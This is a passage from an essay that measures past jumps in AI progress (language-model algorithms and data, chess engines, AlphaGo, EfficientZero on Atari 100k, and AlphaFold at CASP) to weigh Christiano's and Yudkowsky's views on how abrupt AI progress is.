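The largest weakness is the extrapolation. Gundlach's team trained transformers with no more than 29 million parameters, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ho objects that the paper projects its results across about five orders of magnitude of compute, and that the effect of scale might itself change over that range. In the paper's own checks, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger gives a total gain of anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and a second version of the check gives a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction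 still supply most of the gain in these checks, so their ranking is more reliable than the estimated size of the gain.

Ho thinks scale explains part of the measured progress and better data explains another large part. He takes the point about data from Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on fairly raw web text, but they now filter it heavily and also generate text for training. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Their measure, loss on a fixed collection of text, would probably also miss much of the benefit of data chosen to improve performance on particular tasks.

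Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly. They chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models using combinations of the recipes and collections. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text. Six years of improvements in data helped as much as using 12 times more compute, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in recipes.

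Their estimate for both together is 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so here too the improvements seem to overlap.

These results fit Gundlach's finding that changes to the transformer since 2017 have been modest. They also lend some support to Christiano's view, because many people can improve text filtering a little at a time. But progress wasn't perfectly steady. The Pile, a well-known collection, did worse than the one from 2019, probably because it contains a lot of code, patents and scientific papers that don't help with easy questions in ordinary English. The experiments were also small, using at most 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

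*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues that Gundlach's team may have understated the importance of scale. The team gave mixture-of-experts networks a fixed gain of two. Forethought cites two other studies in which the gain grows with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but either would count against Christiano's 2021 prediction that he would be very surprised to see a single clever idea worth a factor of four within a few years. The Chinchilla correction, at 3.7-fold, falls just short of that factor. The later move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, probably exceeds it. Ho puts that gain at roughly tenfold on some mathematics and science benchmarks, although each answer costs much more to produce.

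Methods that improve with scale also bear on Yudkowsky's worry about approaches that look unpromising until late. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a new method could do worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones, so researchers who test only at small scale would reject it. The longer it went unnoticed, the bigger the jump would be when someone used it at full scale. In Forethought's example, an idea that gives a threefold gain today might give a hundredfold gain if it were discovered later, when models used more compute.

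Forethought answers that such ideas become harder to miss as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice. So a field that raises its compute gradually and tries enough unfamiliar designs at each scale should find most of these methods while their advantage is still small. The size of the jumps then depends on how many people are trying unfamiliar designs, which the loss curve does not measure.

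## Chess and Go

Chess and Go allow a rough comparison between a crowded field and a neglected one. In 1951, Alan Turing published the first program that could play a full game of chess, and programmers have tested their engines (chess-playing programs) against each other for decades. Go programs came mostly from individuals, pairs and university groups until DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, assigned 15 to 20 people to its program AlphaGo. Neural networks then changed both games within a few years. If Christiano is right about crowding, neural networks should have caused a much larger jump in Go than in chess.

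### How Elo ratings work

Players and programs in both games have Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))**

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−200/400)), or 76%. A 400-point lead gives 91%.

Each extra 400 Elo points between two players multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. Steady growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the underlying ratio of scores, as *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) points out. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, a straight line is a reasonable default for its trend.

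### The chess record

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played engines against each other on standard computers and kept a rating list until the end of 2023. AI Impacts took its chess series from the leader at the end of each year. These are some of the values, with the later years added:

| End of year | Leading engine | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 |
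| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2,138 |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2,418 |
| 2001 | Chess Tiger 14.0 | 2,709 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 |
| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3,241 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3,406 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3,529 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,586 |

The obvious step is between 2007 and 2008, and AI Impacts gives two different dates and sizes for it. On its page about the likelihood of a jump near AGI, AI Impacts dates the step to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years of progress. Its detailed study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, calls it a four-year jump in 2008.

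From 1984 to 2007 the record rating rose by 56.7 points a year. The next year it rose by 303 points, which is 5.3 years of progress at that rate, or 4.3 after subtracting the year that had passed. So the larger figure is probably the whole gain, and the smaller one is probably the jump by the usual formula.

Part of this jump came from a new computer. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reports that in 2008 the SSDF moved to a machine with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average engine's rating by 120 points. The leading engines had used the same model of processor since 2001, so the move added several years of hardware progress to the ratings at once.

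That leaves 183 points for better software. The record had risen by about 38 points a year between 2001 and 2007, with no new processor. The software gain is still a jump of nearly four years at that slower rate. Two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, kept their hardware fixed in 2008. *ELO progression measured by year* reports that Rybka 3 gained between 87 and 116 points on those lists, a jump of only one or two years at the same rate.

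The SSDF record then stood still for five years. By 2013 it was about 35 points below the 1984–2007 trend. The leaders on the other two lists kept improving, so the standstill may partly reflect which engines the SSDF tested. Houdini led the single-processor ratings on both of those lists from 2011 to 2013 but was never the SSDF's year-end leader.

### Did neural networks show up in chess?

In a September 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano asked whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the graph of chess engine strength. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would jump a bit for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, then level off, then jump again for DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion.

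A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions it reaches. For decades programmers wrote the rules for judging positions by hand. DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, instead trained a neural network by playing against itself. DeepMind never released it, so it does not appear on the rating lists. Leela Chess Zero, a public program, uses the same approach. In 2020 Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, adopted NNUE, a small neural network that runs quickly on an ordinary processor.

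Neural evaluation had almost no visible effect on the SSDF list. SSDF (2020) rated Stockfish 11 at 3,558 in July of that year, with a margin of error of more than 40 points either way. Stockfish 12, which used NNUE, ended the year at 3,573. The record rose 44 points over the whole year, slightly less than its long-run average of 54. It had risen 96 points in 2018, when the leading engine had no neural network. Christiano thought the graph he had posted might need one more data point to show the full effect, but the record rose only 13 points over the next three years. In the final list, which Sandin posted as *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, Leela was four points ahead of Stockfish.

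The other lists show different gains for 2020. For engines on a single processor, *ELO progression measured by year* shows a gain of 38 points on CCRL, about the usual amount, and 125 points on CEGT. CEGT ratings had been rising by 46 points a year, so its 2020 gain is a jump of 1.7 years beyond the expected progress. The two lists calculate ratings with different formulas, and the page cites a suggestion by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that CCRL's formula counts draws twice.

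At this level, draws can keep a large improvement from showing up in the ratings. Suppose a new engine plays 100 games against an old one, winning 9, losing 1 and drawing 90. It scores 54%, which is a lead of only 28 rating points. Without the draws, it would score 90%, a lead of 382 points.

Wasp, a weaker engine, had more room to improve. *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2022-01* reports that it gained at least 114 points when it moved to a neural network, although the list's early ratings for the two versions are based on 140 and 120 games.

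We can also convert the CEGT gain into computing power. According to *The New Chess World Champion* (2014), people once thought that doubling an engine's speed added 50 points, but later estimates were closer to 30. At those rates, 125 points equals 2.5 to 4.2 doublings, or about 6 to 18 times the speed. As with the transformer in translation, a method can save a lot of compute even if its gain looks modest on the usual graph.

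On Christiano's question, neural evaluation produced a jump of between zero and about two years of progress. The ratings measured improvement poorly at the time, so this supports him less than it first appears to.

### Go before and after AlphaGo

As amateur Go players improve, their ranks count down through the kyu grades to 1 kyu and then up from 1 dan. A difference of one rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts.

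From 2006 the best Go programs used Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many partly random games from the resulting position. Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. They gained a bit under a stone a year in a contest against young human players that ended in 2000, and about a stone a year on the online server KGS after 2007. So the move to Monte Carlo methods doesn't stand out much, though the early data are poor. If the best programs of 2012 were at 4 to 5 dan, as Christiano estimated, and had improved by a stone a year, the best programs of 2006 would have been at around 2 or 3 kyu.

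| Date | Program | Strength or result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | Best programs | 4 to 5 amateur dan |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Beat European champion Fan Hui 5–0 |
| January 2016 | Zen19X | Briefly 7 dan on KGS |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world |
| October 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | About 3,200 Elo above the best program of 2012 |

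Christiano read the last figure from a graph DeepMind published. He also read from DeepMind's data that the 2015 version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012. By his count four years had passed, so with a trend of one stone a year, AlphaGo was zero to one year ahead.

AlphaGo Zero was much further ahead of the trend. Christiano put the earlier rate of progress at about 200 Elo points a year, so a gain of 3,200 points was worth 16 years of progress. It came in five years, which makes the jump 11 years. He also said DeepMind treated 230 points as one stone. At one stone a year, the gain was worth 13.9 years, and the jump was about 9 years.

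### Adjusting for hardware

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published *AlphaGo and AI Progress* the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol began. He argued that people were comparing AlphaGo, running on a huge cluster of computers, with programs that hobbyists and small teams ran on modest hardware.

The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. The smallest version DeepMind tested used 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor. Crazy Stone, one of the best earlier programs, used slightly fewer than 48 ordinary processors and no graphics processors. Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from around 2,200, an amateur level, to well over 3,000, a professional level.

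At 200 points a year, those 800 or more points equal at least four years of progress. Brundage judged the smallest version of AlphaGo only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the latest Zen. Comparing programs on similar hardware therefore removes most of AlphaGo's lead.

| Comparison | Before adjusting | After adjusting for hardware |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo (2015) with rival programs | over 4 years ahead | little or no lead |
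| AlphaGo (2015) with the trend from 2012 | 0 to 1 year ahead | up to 1 year behind |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) with the trend from 2012 | 9 to 11 years ahead | 7 to 9 years ahead |

The second row uses Christiano's estimate that extra computing power during play was worth one stone, and the third uses his estimate that it was worth at least two years of progress. The first two rows differ because progress in Go programs had slowed before AlphaGo. Facebook's program darkfmcts3 was at 5 dan in early 2016, about where the best programs had been in 2012. AlphaGo was far ahead of its rivals, but much of its gain made up for the earlier slowdown.

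In Grace's data, earlier programs gained roughly 100 points per doubling of computing power, and less at higher levels. The largest AlphaGo had five to eight doublings more computing power than the smallest, depending on which processors we count, so the older programs might have gained several hundred points from DeepMind's cluster. Brundage suggested testing this, since nobody knew. But adjusting for hardware shouldn't erase the new method's contribution altogether, because DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's networks could match the best tree-search programs without looking ahead at all.

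Grace estimates that faster hardware supplied about half of the earlier progress in Go, so that trend already includes ordinary hardware growth. An adjustment for computing power should remove only the effect of what DeepMind bought beyond that growth, or it will understate the jump.

Brundage also wanted to adjust for data and effort. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, and he said it would be more impressive if DeepMind could train it by self-play alone. AlphaGo Zero was trained that way, which largely answers his point about data, but it needed an enormous amount of training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reports a 300,000-fold increase in training compute between the two systems in its title.

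### What Christiano and Yudkowsky made of it

In January 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo broke the trend in computer Go by at least a decade, and that this was evidence against smooth progress. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump, and said rapid progress was possible in Go because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go." He first granted that DeepMind was about 5 years ahead of its nearest competition. He raised this to 7 to 9 years after recalculating with Elo ratings, and later settled on 10.

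The jump Christiano concedes meets AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial one. It is about as large as Yudkowsky claimed in 2016, though it came from a program released in 2017. Christiano could concede this because his claim is about crowded fields.

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones, as he distrusted any measure that might have been chosen in hindsight. He thought that going from 5-dan amateur to top professional in four years was a huge leap, and he doubted that the programs of 2012 had reached 5-dan. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed Elo difference, and that the trend he relied on had been published before AlphaGo. Changing the units moves the AlphaGo Zero estimate by about two years, which is too little to explain the jump.

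In 2011, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage notes was one year off. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had expected it to take another decade. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman says he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol, partly because of the earlier trend and DeepMind's much greater spending. His bet came after the Fan Hui match, so it was easier than Yamashita's forecast. But both suggest that people could see AlphaGo's 2016 victory as part of a gradual trend before it happened. Neither is evidence about AlphaGo Zero, which made the large jump.

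Yudkowsky also used AlphaGo to illustrate his point that a weaker version of a technology can have nearly all the parts of the stronger one but almost none of the effect. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him as saying that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology and still broke the trend. I think he is right that the jump in performance would have been hard to predict from a list of AlphaGo's components.

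### Crowding and the other differences between the games

The two records fit Christiano's prediction. Chess jumped by one to four years of progress in 2008 and by at most about two years when neural networks arrived, while Go, the neglected game, jumped by around ten. The above-trend part of the 2008 chess gain was 13% of the total rise in the SSDF record from 1984 to 2023. If Go programs improved by about a stone a year from 1980 to 2012, the above-trend part of AlphaGo Zero's gain was a fifth to a quarter of all progress from 1980 to 2017.

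Crowding is only one possible reason for the contrast. Chess programmers could write fairly good rules for judging a position, starting with the value of the pieces, but Go programmers could not. A network that learned to judge positions could therefore improve Go programs much more than chess programs. Chess engines were also far stronger than any human by then and drew many of their games with each other, while draws are very rare in Go. Either difference could have produced the same contrast even if equal numbers of people had worked on both games, and two games are too few to show which explanation is right.

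We don't have a good measure of crowding either. Grace lists the kinds of teams behind Go programs but doesn't count the hours they worked. Some of the best chess engines also had a single author. Robert Houdart wrote Houdini alone, but he drew heavily on ideas and open-source engines that other people had put online. Chess may have had an advantage more because many people shared their work and constantly tested it than because any one team was large.

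DeepMind's investment also arrived suddenly, which affects what the Go case implies about other neglected problems. Brundage suggests that if the same project had started 10 or 20 years later, better hardware might have taken Go programs from amateur to superhuman play in one leap. Christiano accepted that if AI systems' ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero did, it would improve extremely fast, but he expected research on using AI to improve AI to be crowded long before that point.

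AlphaZero may have been a bigger jump on a broader measure, the number of games that one system can learn to play well. It used the same method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and its successor MuZero added Atari games. AI Impacts has heard the claim that this was a discontinuity but has not investigated it. It also asks whether anyone had tried to improve on that measure before AlphaZero.

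## Learning Atari games from two hours of play

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, learned board games and Atari games without being given the rules. But its strongest Atari results took 20 billion frames (single images of the screen) per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. In November 2021, a team from Tsinghua University, Berkeley and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute released EfficientZero, a modified MuZero that beat the average human score after about two hours of play per game.

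Yudkowsky first thought this might refute Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI, but three weeks later he conceded that the episode favored Christiano's view. Their exchange is useful because they had to work out how big the jump was before they could argue about what it meant.

### A score relative to human players

The benchmark, Atari 100k, covers 26 games and lets a program choose 100,000 actions in each. Each action lasts four frames, so the program plays for 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, compare this with the training of DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari program, which took 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours.

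Games award points very differently, so researchers convert each raw score:

**human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)**

Scores are scaled so that random button-pressing gets 0% and a human tester with about two hours of practice gets 100%. In Breakout, random play earned 1.7 points and the human earned 30.5. EfficientZero earned 406.5, which is 404.8 points above random play compared with the human's 28.8, for a score of about 1,400%. In Alien it scored only 13%.

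| Program | Mean over 26 games | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SimPLe (2019) | 44.3% | 14.4% |
| MuZero, on the same two hours | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| SPR (2020), the previous best | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientZero (2021) | 190.4% | 116.0% |

The conference version of *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* gives slightly different figures for EfficientZero, 194.3% and 109.0%.

The mean depends heavily on a few games. Breakout supplies 28% of EfficientZero's total, and Breakout and Demon Attack together supply 43%. Without those two games, EfficientZero's mean falls to 118%, and the ratio of its mean to SPR's falls from 2.7 to 1.6. SPR scored higher than EfficientZero on seven of the 26 games.

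The median can also shift a lot because of a single game. EfficientZero beat the human on 14 games, scoring 115% on the 14th best and only 74% on the 15th. If it had done badly on just one of those 14, its median would have dropped to about 95%, which is below human level.

### Planning with better predictions

MuZero converts the screen into an internal state, a list of numbers that summarises the situation. It predicts how that state will change after each possible action, how much reward will follow, and which actions look promising. A tree search, similar to the ones in Go programs, uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions before choosing the next action.

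The search is only as good as the predictions, and MuZero had little data to learn them from. Its training corrected the predicted states only indirectly, through errors in predicting rewards, long-term value and the choice of action. This indirect correction is enough with billions of frames but not with two hours of play.

EfficientZero gets more information from each step. After acting, it converts the real next screen into an internal state and trains its predictor to match that state. The state contains at least a few hundred numbers, while a reward is a single number and often zero. SPR had already used a similar training signal, but it didn't plan ahead. EfficientZero combined SPR's kind of prediction with MuZero's kind of planning.

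Ye and colleagues made two other changes. EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, it's easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to predict the exact frame. The program also uses fewer steps from old recordings of its own play, since they show the choices of a weaker player, and estimates what would follow by planning with its current skills.

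The team then removed each change in turn. Without the matching of predicted and real states, the mean fell from 190.4% to 88.1% and the median from 116.0% to 34.0%. Removing either of the other two changes left a mean just under 150%. State matching mattered most, but no single change produced the whole gain.

### From scores to samples

Yudkowsky raised the result on 3 November. He considered MuZero the central current approach to AGI, and DeepMind had put substantial effort into it, so a huge improvement on MuZero would count for more than a huge improvement on a peripheral task. He also warned that he didn't know how much play MuZero would have needed to do equally well.

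Yudkowsky described EfficientZero as learning from 100,000 frames, but the benchmark allows 100,000 steps, which is 400,000 frames. The version of MuZero that used less data had trained on 200 million frames, so the largest possible gain in data efficiency was 500-fold, not the 2,000-fold his figure implied. Even 500-fold was far too high as an estimate, because MuZero reached much higher scores with its additional training.

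Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, looked at the scores instead. The paper described EfficientZero as 170% and 180% better than the previous best. Shah first read this as 1.7 and 1.8 times as good, which he didn't find very impressive. He then realised it meant 2.7 and 2.8 times as good, which he called a bigger deal, though still not crazy.

Yudkowsky answered that a ratio of scores was nearly meaningless, and asked for the equivalent gain in samples, or amount of play. Shah thought the request was reasonable but expected the measurement to be noisy, because Atari programs often stop improving with more play.

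In *EfficientZero*, Gwern (2021) estimated that the sample-efficient version of MuZero would need about 3.8 times as much play to match EfficientZero. After the same amount of play, EfficientZero's mean score was about 190% and MuZero's was about 50%. He guessed that scores at this stage were still rising roughly linearly with play, so he divided 190 by 50.

This is still a ratio of scores, which the straight-line assumption turns into a ratio of samples. The answer depends on the scores used. The paper's own mean for MuZero gives 3.4, the medians give 5.1, and SPR, the actual record holder, gives 2.7 or 2.8. If the older programs were already learning more slowly by the end of their two hours, all these numbers are too low. If they would have levelled off below 190%, the equivalent gain is undefined.

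When Yudkowsky emailed the paper's first author to ask, the author replied that the team hadn't measured this systematically because long training runs take too much time and computing power. So fourfold was a sensible guess, and nobody had a better estimate.

### The gain in doublings

The next day, Christiano compared the fourfold estimate with earlier progress. He guessed that MuZero had been a twofold improvement on the best method from a year earlier, and that this method had perhaps been a fourfold improvement on the one from the year before that. He said that, on his view, fourfold, twofold and fourfold gains in successive years were not astonishing.

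Fourfold is two doublings and twofold is one, so his guesses imply three doublings in two years, or 1.5 a year. A gain can then be converted into years:

**years of progress = log₂(gain) ÷ 1.5**

| New gain in samples | Doublings | Years of progress at the earlier rate | Size of jump if it took one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 years |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 years |
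| 100-fold | 6.6 | 4.4 | 3.4 years |

Every input here is a participant's guess. Gwern guessed the fourfold gain, and Christiano guessed the earlier rate. The larger gains reflect Yudkowsky's first guess, which was between tenfold and a hundredfold.

The elapsed time is uncertain too. Gwern compared EfficientZero with MuZero, which DeepMind had published two years earlier. A fourfold gain over two years is 0.7 years behind the trend. Christiano said that more of the progress would belong to the year before EfficientZero, and less to EfficientZero, if another program had been better than MuZero in 2020, as SPR was.

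A measured rate was also available to compare with his guess. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compared how many frames published programs needed to reach fixed scores on 57 Atari games. Sample efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score chosen. At those rates, a fourfold gain would take 1.7 to 3 years, and a hundredfold gain would take about 5.5 to 10.

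Dorner's series isn't a perfect match, because it uses more games and mostly programs that trained for far longer than two hours. Its progress was also uneven, with very little improvement in 2016 and none on the full set of games in 2020. When EfficientZero appeared, Dorner commented online that it didn't seem extremely off-trend but was a bit more than he would have expected that year.

The size of the gain therefore matters more than the choice of trend. Under any of these rates, a fourfold gain is at most moderately surprising, while a hundredfold gain would have been a notable jump.

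### Had anyone tried hard before?

Rapid earlier progress can be a sign that a problem had been neglected. Dorner notes that two of the best low-sample results of 2019 essentially used Rainbow, an improved DQN from 2017, with different settings. He took them as a sign more of renewed attention to learning from little data than of new ideas. Gwern explains that a DQN becomes about ten times as sample-efficient if it trains more often on its stored experience. This takes more computing time, which most Atari researchers were trying to save because the simulators produce new frames with so little computation.

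If people can get a tenfold improvement by changing settings, they haven't yet used up the easy gains. Christiano thought easy gains also remained when EfficientZero broke the record. The previous record belonged to SPR, which came from an academic group much smaller than DeepMind, and MuZero had never held it. He thought that simply combining SPR and MuZero would have beaten it comfortably.

The published scores somewhat support this. If we take the better of SPR and MuZero on each game, the mean is 91%, compared with 70% for SPR alone. This is a generous way to combine them, because we choose the winner after seeing the results. But it would close about a sixth of the gap to EfficientZero without any new technique.

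It was harder to establish how much DeepMind had tried. Christiano said he would be surprised if DeepMind had worked on this measure in 2020 at least as hard as EfficientZero's developers and failed to make significant progress. In that case, he might have given a new project of similar size only a 10 to 20% chance of a big advance. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the discussion, suggested that DeepMind's lack of effort could also count against Christiano's view. DeepMind believed sample efficiency and games were steps toward AGI, so if it had neglected them, people weren't working directly on the problems they thought important.

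Christiano replied that learning Atari games in two hours wasn't a very interesting problem, even for research on sample efficiency, and that DeepMind plausibly agreed. Ngo asked why DeepMind had then put so much work into Atari. Christiano answered that there are many Atari problems, and that this one was mostly about learning to see the screen quickly, which has little to do with how people learn such games or with anything of economic value.

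Beth Barnes, a researcher who had called the state-matching idea "super obvious", then asked a friend at DeepMind about it. The friend said DeepMind had tried the idea before focusing on data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and seemed to have ignored it for a while. At almost the same time, DeepMind published its own paper, which added a similar training signal to MuZero. Gwern read the paper's graphs as showing about a fivefold gain in sample efficiency over ordinary MuZero, on a different set of games.

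The friend's account is second-hand, and the two gains are hard to compare because they were measured on different sets of games. Still, the DeepMind paper is good evidence that a much larger laboratory could have found what EfficientZero's developers found. It fits Christiano's explanation that the larger laboratory had mostly been working on other measures.

This explanation doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry that the decisive work on AGI may also come from a neglected field. EfficientZero is evidence about what happens in a neglected field, but not about whether the decisive work on AGI will happen in one.

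### Exciting news

On 5 November Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked why the conversation hadn't stopped at the fourfold estimate. Yudkowsky hadn't disputed Christiano's series of four, two and four, yet he had opened by suggesting that the result might falsify Christiano's view. Yudkowsky agreed that this was confusing and probably his fault. He said that a fourfold gain over two years was the standard speed of software improvement and didn't challenge Christiano's view at all, but that he wasn't yet confident fourfold was right.

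Three weeks later, Christiano listed three things that had turned out as his view suggested. The gain looked much smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results, and DeepMind didn't appear to care much about this measure. He said he would have moved toward Yudkowsky's view if only one of the three had happened. Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point", meaning that Christiano's view had predicted the evidence better. Neither man treated the episode as a reason to change his views much.

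Yudkowsky blamed part of his mistake on the "winner's curse" of exciting news. Of the thousands of papers published every year, the few that reach forecasters tend to be the ones that sound most dramatic, so forecasters will usually overestimate their importance at first. EfficientZero's abstract, for example, correctly states that the program came close to DQN's performance with 500 times less data, but DQN was six years old and wasn't designed to learn from two hours of play.

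Earlier forecasts can also correct for excitement. In the comments under Gwern's post, Matthew Barnett recalled a 2016 survey that asked AI experts about a similar milestone, beating human novices at half of the Atari games after only 20 minutes of play. The experts gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2021. Gwern estimated that EfficientZero would be at about 30% of the human tester's level after 20 minutes, and thought this might be enough to beat a novice. The survey didn't define a novice, and under another wording the experts gave a 25% chance that the milestone was at least 20 years away. Even so, the timing would not have surprised many of them.

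### After 2021

Researchers kept working on learning from little data. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) also covers continuous control, in which a program sets quantities such as the force on a robot's joint instead of choosing from a short list of buttons. The first EfficientZero had handled such tasks only by dividing each quantity into five levels. Another later system, BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), also aimed at human-level Atari play with human-level efficiency.

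It is unclear whether progress on Atari 100k has been smooth since 2021, and a list of record scores wouldn't be enough to tell. Programs can exceed the human score, so a single game can still change the mean a lot. If a new program doubled EfficientZero's points in Breakout and matched it in every other game, the mean would rise by 54 percentage points and the median wouldn't change. A fair test would have to measure how much play each older program needs to match its successor, but EfficientZero's developers had found this too expensive.

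## Protein structure prediction and AlphaFold

Many researchers had spent their careers on protein structure prediction, whereas few had tried hard to build systems that learn Atari games from two hours of play. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a three-dimensional shape that strongly affects what it does. Biologists can determine the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein. Structure prediction means calculating the shape from the order of the amino acids, usually with help from the sequences of related proteins.

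In 2018 DeepMind entered the field's main contest for the first time, with a program called AlphaFold, and won. Two years later AlphaFold 2 did so well that the organisers considered the problem largely solved for single proteins. These were DeepMind's most famous results since AlphaGo, in a field with far more researchers than computer Go.

### A blind contest and its score

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), in 1994, according to *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't made public, so teams can't tune their programs to the answers. Teams receive the sequences and usually have three weeks to submit predictions, which independent assessors compare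 with the experimental structures.

The main score is GDT_TS, or GDT for short. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) explains, a program lays the predicted structure over the real one as closely as it can and then calculates

**GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4**

P1 is the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true position, P2 is the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. If the four percentages are 30, 50, 70 and 90, the score is their average, 60.

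A random prediction scores between 20 and 30. A score above about 50 usually means the overall shape is right, and one above about 75 means many of the atomic details are too, according to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), their report on the 2018 round. The practical maximum is below 100 because the experimental structures also contain errors.

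The easiest targets resemble proteins with known structures, which a program can use as templates. The hardest, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative among the known structures. They are the better test of whether a program can predict a protein's structure from its sequence.

### The hardest targets from 2006 to 2020

| Round | Best GDT on the hardest targets | Best contact precision |
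| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006–2012 (CASP7–10) | nearly flat | a little over 20% |
| 2014 (CASP11) | slight gain | 27% |
| 2016 (CASP12) | about 40 | 47% |
| 2018 (CASP13, AlphaFold) | about 58 | 70–74% |
| 2020 (CASP14, AlphaFold 2) | about 85 | 75% |

The GDT scores for 2016 and 2018 are the least reliable because they come from *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018), in which a blogger summarises an expert's post. The organisers' curve, which uses the best prediction from any team, was above 60 for the hardest targets in 2018. The score of 85 for 2020 comes from the same kind of curve in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021).

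Contact precision measures how well a program guesses which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein, an intermediate step in predicting its structure. It is the share of the program's most confident guesses that are right. A program can make these guesses by comparing the same protein across many species. Two amino acids that touch tend to change together over evolution, because a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful.

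For a quarter of a century, researchers had tried with little success to predict which amino acids in a protein touch by finding those that change together across related proteins. One obstacle was that if A touches B and B touches C, A and C also change together, even if they don't touch. Statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once addressed this problem and nearly doubled the precision of predictions between 2014 and 2016, before DeepMind was involved. In 2018 several teams reached about 70% precision using deep networks that treat the table of pairs as an image. Extending the 2014–2016 gain in a straight line gives 67% for that year, so on this measure 2018 was less than a year ahead of the trend.

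*Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (2021) puts the best contact precision at 74.4% in 2018 and 75.1% in 2020. Contact precision had reflected the earlier progress, but it barely rose in the 2020 round, even though the accuracy of the final structures made its largest jump.

### AlphaFold in 2018

The blogger's figures came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who had competed in the 2018 round with his own method. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), he calculated that AlphaFold had improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. Rounds are two years apart, so AlphaFold made about 3.6 years of progress in two, a jump of about 1.6 years.

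Later results support this estimate. By 2020 other teams had surpassed AlphaFold's 2018 performance, which suggests that its lead was at most two years, although DeepMind had helped them by explaining its method.

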